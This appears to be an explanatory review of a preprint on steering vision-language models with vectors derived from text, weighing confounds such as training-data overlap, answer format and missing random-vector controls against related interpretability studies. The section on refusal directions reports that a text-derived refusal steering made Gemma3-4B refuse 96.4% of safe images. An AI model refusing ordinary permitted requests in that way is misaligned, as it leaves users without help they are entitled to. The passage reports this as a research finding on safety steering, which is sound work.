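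For PaliGemma2-10B on CLEVR, two of the preprint's tables give different gains for mean shift and prompting. Mean shift gains 9.8 points in the results table and 12.0 in the table of significance tests, while prompting gains 0.0 in the first and 2.0 in the second. The figures for SAE vectors and the probe match. Both gains for mean shift are large enough on 450 questions to support the conclusion that it raised the score, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

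### Why Idefics3 improved so much on CLEVR

Idefics3's improvement on CLEVR, from 269 to 423 correct answers out of 450, is by far the largest in the study and too large to be luck. The other vectors had a similar effect. The SAE vector raised accuracy by 28.2 points and the probe raised it by 24.7.

Idefics3 had already been trained on this task. Laurençon and colleagues list CLEVR in the data for its last training stage, with 70,000 images and 699,989 question-answer pairs. CLEVR-Math, a related dataset, added another 788,650 pairs. Both datasets were part of The Cauldron, a collection of training data that Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues first assembled for Idefics2, the model's predecessor, in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024). Super-CLEVR is not on the list of Idefics3's training data.

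Before steering, Idefics3 surprisingly scored only 59.8% on a dataset it had trained on, lower than its 66.5% on the harder Super-CLEVR. Gan and colleagues call this curious but don't explain it. The simplest explanation is that Idefics3 could already count in CLEVR scenes, but something about the test, perhaps the wording of the prompt, kept it from doing so reliably. If so, steering recovered a trained skill, which is useful, but the vector from text did not teach the model to see anything new. This would also explain why Super-CLEVR improved by only 2.0 points, since Idefics3 had no comparable training to recover there.

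The researchers explain that small gain by saying that a more difficult dataset is harder to improve on. This fits the PaliGemma2 models, which score much lower on Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR, but not Idefics3, which scored higher on Super-CLEVR until it was steered. Recovered training may not fully explain the results either, because both PaliGemma2 models also improved on CLEVR, by roughly 10 to 15 points.

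### Other ways to raise a score

A model can count correctly and still lose marks for the form of its answer. Laurençon and colleagues give an example from VQAv2, a test where answers should be one or two words long. GPT-4V scored 77.2, while moondream2, which has only 1.9 billion parameters but had trained on some of the test's data, scored 79.4. The same researchers also found that Idefics2 had trouble following instructions about format. In the CLEVR test, Idefics3 had to reply with only a number. If it sometimes wrote a sentence instead, a counting vector made from number words could have raised its score just by making a bare number more likely.

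A good objection to this is that the Super-CLEVR test used the same instruction, and Idefics3 did reasonably well there without steering. A format problem would therefore have to be specific to CLEVR, which is possible if the model had learned a particular style of answer for those scenes. Reading the wrong answers would quickly show whether the model had counted correctly but used the wrong format ("There are four" instead of "4") or had miscounted ("5").

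Another possibility is that the vector acts as a cue. It could mark the question more strongly as spatial, which would lead the later layers to check where objects are in the image instead of relying on where they usually are. This fits the larger effect of text tokens on spatial relations. Gan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that steering helps with spatial questions because it highlights objects' features and positions, while counting needs a view of the whole scene. The poor results of prompting are weak evidence against the idea, since an instruction is also a cue, but a vector may be a stronger cue than a sentence.

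The results with mismatched vectors make the role of the concept less clear. In PaliGemma2-3B, the vector for "attribute" also improved accuracy on spatial relations, as did the vector for "entity", though by less. Gan and colleagues think these vectors may help the model identify the objects in the question. But all the vectors are derived from the same kind of short sentence by the same subtraction, so they may share a component that isn't specific to any one concept. If that component causes the improvement, the term "spatial steering" would be misleading.

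### Missing controls

The preprint does not compare its vectors with random ones. A fair comparison would use random vectors of the same length and give each one the same search over 96 combinations of layer and strength, because the best of 96 settings can improve results slightly even when the direction is meaningless. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) includes a comparison with random vectors and finds a large difference. In a model that guides a robot, a mean vector made the model reason before acting in up to 100% of cases, while random vectors did so in at most 3%. Meaningful and random vectors are harder to tell apart by accuracy, since a random vector could also raise accuracy by disrupting a habit that causes errors.

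Running the steered models on blank images would show how much of a gain depends on the picture. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* reports this test on CV-Bench for LLaVA-1.5-7B, another multimodal model. One round of fine-tuning raised its counting accuracy on blank images from 16.0% to 36.1%, although accuracy with the real images fell from 53.3% to 39.1%. Because blank images contain nothing to count, the rise can only reflect a change in which numbers the model prefers to answer. A counting vector could also shift those preferences, which might explain the gains from steering on CV-Bench, since they are only a few points.

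Spatial questions need a different check, because a model that favours the first option can score higher just by favouring it less. Asking each question twice with the options swapped, and counting it as correct only if both answers are right, would remove that gain.

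## What it means for text and vision to share representations

Gan and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that multimodal models have "unified cross-modal representations". Their argument has two premises:

1. Adding a vector derived from text changes how a multimodal model answers questions about images.
2. The vector could do this only if the model represents the concept in a common form for text and images.

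The first premise is well supported, even if many of the gains come to only a few questions. The second is harder to assess because "a common form" can mean several things:

- **Same location:** the hidden states of image tokens lie in the region that words occupy.
- **Same direction:** the difference between, say, happy and sad points the same way in text and in images.
- **Same effect:** a vector from text changes the model's output in the same way as a vector from images.
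- **Same components:** the same parts of the network process the concept in both cases.

A model can represent text and images in different locations but still use the same direction for a concept in both. Suppose hidden states have two entries, with a happy sentence at (1, 0), a sad sentence at (−1, 0), a happy picture at (1, 10) and a sad picture at (−1, 10). The happy picture is 2 units from the sad picture and 10 units from the happy sentence, so text and images are in different locations. But the step from sad to happy is (2, 0) for both sentences and pictures.

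### The same location

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested where image representations lie in a language model's feature space. They connected the image encoder CLIP to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and trained only the linear projection between the two. Because the language model's weights didn't change, they could still use the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These SAEs learned their directions from text, so they should reconstruct an image token's hidden state accurately from a few directions only if it resembles the hidden states of words.

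The researchers measured the reconstruction error and the number of active directions at every layer. They also asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three most active directions matched anything in the picture. On all three measures, image tokens came to resemble text only at around layer 18 of 26.

Even this late fit doesn't occur in every model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found it again in Gemma 2 models but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where image tokens fitted the text SAEs poorly at every layer. When they trained the projection to reduce the SAEs' reconstruction error as well as the usual error in the model's answers, image tokens fitted from the first layer in every language model they tried. Images and text can therefore share a common location, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

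Kravets and colleagues changed only the image tokens covering one object in each of 100 photographs, using SAE directions from text to remove or replace the object. A language model scored each resulting description 0 for failure, 1 for success with invented details and 2 for clean success. With the image encoder DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the average score for replacement was 1.46 after the special training and 0.06 without it, but with CLIP the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.18. A good fit to the text SAEs is evidently not enough for this kind of steering to work. The researchers attribute CLIP's poor results to its weak record of where objects are.

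Given these findings, the best layer for spatial relations in PaliGemma2-3B seems surprisingly early. Gan and colleagues selected layer 5 through a search, but image tokens did not fit until about layer 18 in Venhoff and colleagues' model, which uses a version of the same backbone. There are at least three possible explanations. The vector may work mainly through the question's tokens, which are words and should fit at any layer. It may also still be present when the image tokens begin to fit, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Or PaliGemma2's training, which changed every weight of the backbone, may have made image tokens fit earlier than they can when the backbone is frozen.

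### The same direction and the same effect

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* derived vectors for six emotions twice, once from stories and once from images. In three multimodal models, the two vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet when added to the image tokens of photographs of faces, the text vectors changed the model's reading of the emotion about as much as the image vectors did. Random vectors had almost no effect.

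A simple example shows how such different directions could have equal effects. Let the text vector be (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the image vector (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine similarity is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If later layers respond only to the first entry, the two vectors have exactly the same effect. Later layers might instead respond to the second and third entries separately, with both responses leading to the word "angry". The model would then have two representations of anger that produce the same answer. The steering results are compatible with either explanation.

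Another test in the same study suggests that the emotions have similar relations to one another in text and in images, even though the individual directions differ. The researchers found the rotation that best aligned five of the six text vectors with their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image collections, the rotated sixth vector had a cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.53 with its counterpart, well above chance.

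This is good evidence for transfer across modality, because the researchers derived the vectors from text and added them only to image tokens. It doesn't test transfer across training, because the vectors came from the multimodal models themselves. The researchers also added much larger vectors, half the average length of a hidden state, whereas Gan and colleagues' strongest SAE and probe vectors in the accuracy tests were roughly 3% to 8% of that average.

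### Transfer in models that also generate images

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* extends the question to three models that produce images as well as text: UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. For each of eight concepts, the researchers derived one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of images. They added each vector to the tokens the model was generating, in both text and images. A language model then judged which of two unlabeled outputs, one steered and one unsteered, showed more of the concept.

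The researchers averaged this success rate over a range of strengths to give a score A. For images, they defined recovery as

recovery = A(text vector on images) / A(image vector on images)

and they defined it for text in the corresponding way. A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as one derived from the same kind of output. These are the averages over the three models and several ranges of layers:

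| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Values above 1 arise partly because the image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid were not very good at steering images, which makes the text vectors look better by comparison.

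UniAR's hidden states resemble the example with the happy and sad pictures. In its middle layers, the mean for happy images is over ten times as far from the mean for happy sentences as from the mean for sad images. Even so, the happy–sad vectors from text and images have a cosine similarity of 0.47. Similar directions help, but text vectors also steer images in Emu3.5, where the similarity is close to zero for every concept except colour.

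The near-total failure for left and right may be compatible with Gan and colleagues' study, where the largest CV-Bench gains were on spatial relations. "Left" minus "right" is a value direction, while their spatial vector is closer to a topic direction. A model might lack a direction for "left" that text and vision share, yet still have a shared direction for the topic of spatial relations.

The left–right vectors also failed in most settings even when the researchers used them on the kind of output they came from. A vector that can't steer text reveals little about whether text and images share a direction. The image vectors may have failed partly because the researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an image. Moving a cup from right to left mainly changes which tokens represent the cup, so averaging could remove much of the difference. The result therefore doesn't refute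 the 2025 study, but it doesn't support the study either, because the researchers didn't test a topic direction.

### From images to words

Transfer from images to text is less reliable for most of the concepts in the table. An earlier study by Wang and Li (2026), *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*, found an even stronger asymmetry. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* summarizes that study as finding good transfer from text to image generation but poor transfer in the other direction. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, a model with separate weights for generating language and images, and they tested text with closed questions instead of free descriptions. These differences could explain much of the disagreement, although Wang and Li also found limited transfer in models that generate text and images the same way.

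Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce only text in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They averaged the differences in the model's hidden states across 100 pairs of images, with and without a concept such as "cat". They then added the resulting vector while the model answered and checked whether the answer named the concept. At the best layer, the success rate averaged over six models was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice.

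The vectors from Deng and colleagues are limited evidence of a common representation, because the hidden states came from the last token of the input, where the model prepares its answer, and not from the image tokens. By that point the model may already have converted the image's content into something close to words. The vectors show that images can produce states that lead to the right word, which must be true of any model that can describe pictures.

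Their geometry experiment is more relevant to whether steering improves understanding. They derived a vector from diagrams with and without auxiliary lines, the extra lines that people draw to solve a problem. Adding it made words such as "parallel" more likely, but not words for the next step, such as "connect". The accuracy of the best model, Gemma3-27B, rose by only 1.6%, and none of the three models they tested improved significantly. A vector can evidently make the name of a visual concept more likely without helping the model use the concept.

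### A shared direction with an image component

Refusal provides a case in which a text direction transfers but also picks up something unwanted. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, averaged a model's hidden states for harmful text requests that it refused and subtracted the average for harmless requests that it accepted. They scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction d, then steered with

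h' = h + α(h · d)d

The number h · d measures how far the hidden state already points towards refusal. If it is positive, steering pushes further towards refusal, and if it is negative, steering pushes towards acceptance.

In most layers of the first three models the researchers examined, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried some information about safety in images. But the models also refused many safe images, and at layer 10 Gemma3-4B refused 96.4% of safe images. The researchers found that image representations generally pointed towards refusal, whatever the images showed.

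They corrected this by averaging the hidden states for plain images in random colours and subtracting that average before measuring h · d. For example, suppose h · d is 4 for a safe picture, 6 for an unsafe one and 5 for the average of the plain images. Without the correction, steering pushes both pictures towards refusal. With it, the values become −1 and 1, and steering pushes only the unsafe picture towards refusal. In all three models, h · d separated safe from unsafe images much better after the correction.

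Gan and colleagues' method is different because it adds the same vector regardless of the hidden state. But their vectors could also overlap with whatever distinguishes images from text in general. If so, adding one to the image tokens would change more than the intended concept. If all their vectors shared the same overlap, it might even help explain why the vectors for "attribute" and "entity" improved accuracy on spatial relations. An easy check would be to compare each vector with the average hidden state of plain images.

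### The same components

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the parts of a model that perform the same task on text and on images. They wrote five tasks in matching text and image versions, such as counting the bananas in a list of words and in a picture. For each version they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives unhelpful input.

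Across three models, the text and image circuits overlapped by only 18% on average, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance. The researchers then divided each circuit into three stages and swapped them between the two versions:

| Stage | Average overlap | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the list or picture | Almost none | Performance falls to the level of random components |
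| Processing the question | 12% | Little loss |
| Producing the answer | 38% | Little loss |

The model therefore treats text and images more similarly than the low overlap suggests. The components that handle the question and the answer differ between text and images, but they perform much the same functions. Only the processing of the list or picture is specific to one modality.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image tokens gradually become more similar to the matching text, but mostly after the model has already used them to process the question. To make the later states available sooner, they ran the model once, recorded the image tokens' hidden states at a late layer and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the image and text versions. The same procedure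 usually helped less on the text versions, so the extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain.

This result shows that a more text-like representation of an image can improve answers, but not that Gan and colleagues' vectors work by making image tokens more text-like. Mean shift subtracts one set of words from another, which removes most of what words have in common.

### What steering the question can show

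The gains in Idefics3 from steering the question, which leaves the image's hidden states unchanged, show why the second premise is too strong. The formula for attention shows how such gains could arise without a common direction. In simplified form, ignoring adjustments for position and length, a question token with hidden state q gives an image token with hidden state k the score

s = (Aq) · (Bk)

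where A and B are matrices learned in training. The higher the score, the more information the question token takes from that image token. Adding αv to the question token changes the score by α(Av) · (Bk). The vector v therefore doesn't have to resemble anything in the image token, because the two matrices can translate between different directions. If text marks a property along (1, 0) and images mark it along (0, 1), A can leave the first unchanged while B turns the second into (1, 0).

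The same formula may explain why steering the question helped more with spatial relations. Adding the vector to the image tokens changes every patch's score by the same amount, α(Aq) · (Bv). In that layer, this can increase attention to the image as a whole but can't favour one patch over another. Steering the question can change patches' scores by different amounts, so it might direct attention to the relevant objects. Gan and colleagues did not measure attention under steering, so this remains a hypothesis.

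The colour demonstration is stronger evidence that text and images share content, because it added the vectors only to the image tokens. It supports the claim that the vectors have the same effect in text and images, unless they merely made colour words more likely. Showing that text and images share the same direction would also require comparing the text-derived "red" vector with one derived from images.

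A picture with two coloured halves would test whether the vector changes how the model represents the image or only how it answers. If adding "red" to the left half changes the answer about the left but not the right, the vector must be changing how the model represents that half. Kravets and colleagues came close to this test when they edited single objects. In their specially trained model with DINOv2, 59 of 100 replacements changed the object without adding invented details. The spatial vector has no comparable result. Gan and colleagues propose comparing their text vectors with vectors derived from multimodal models, which would at least show whether the two point in similar directions.
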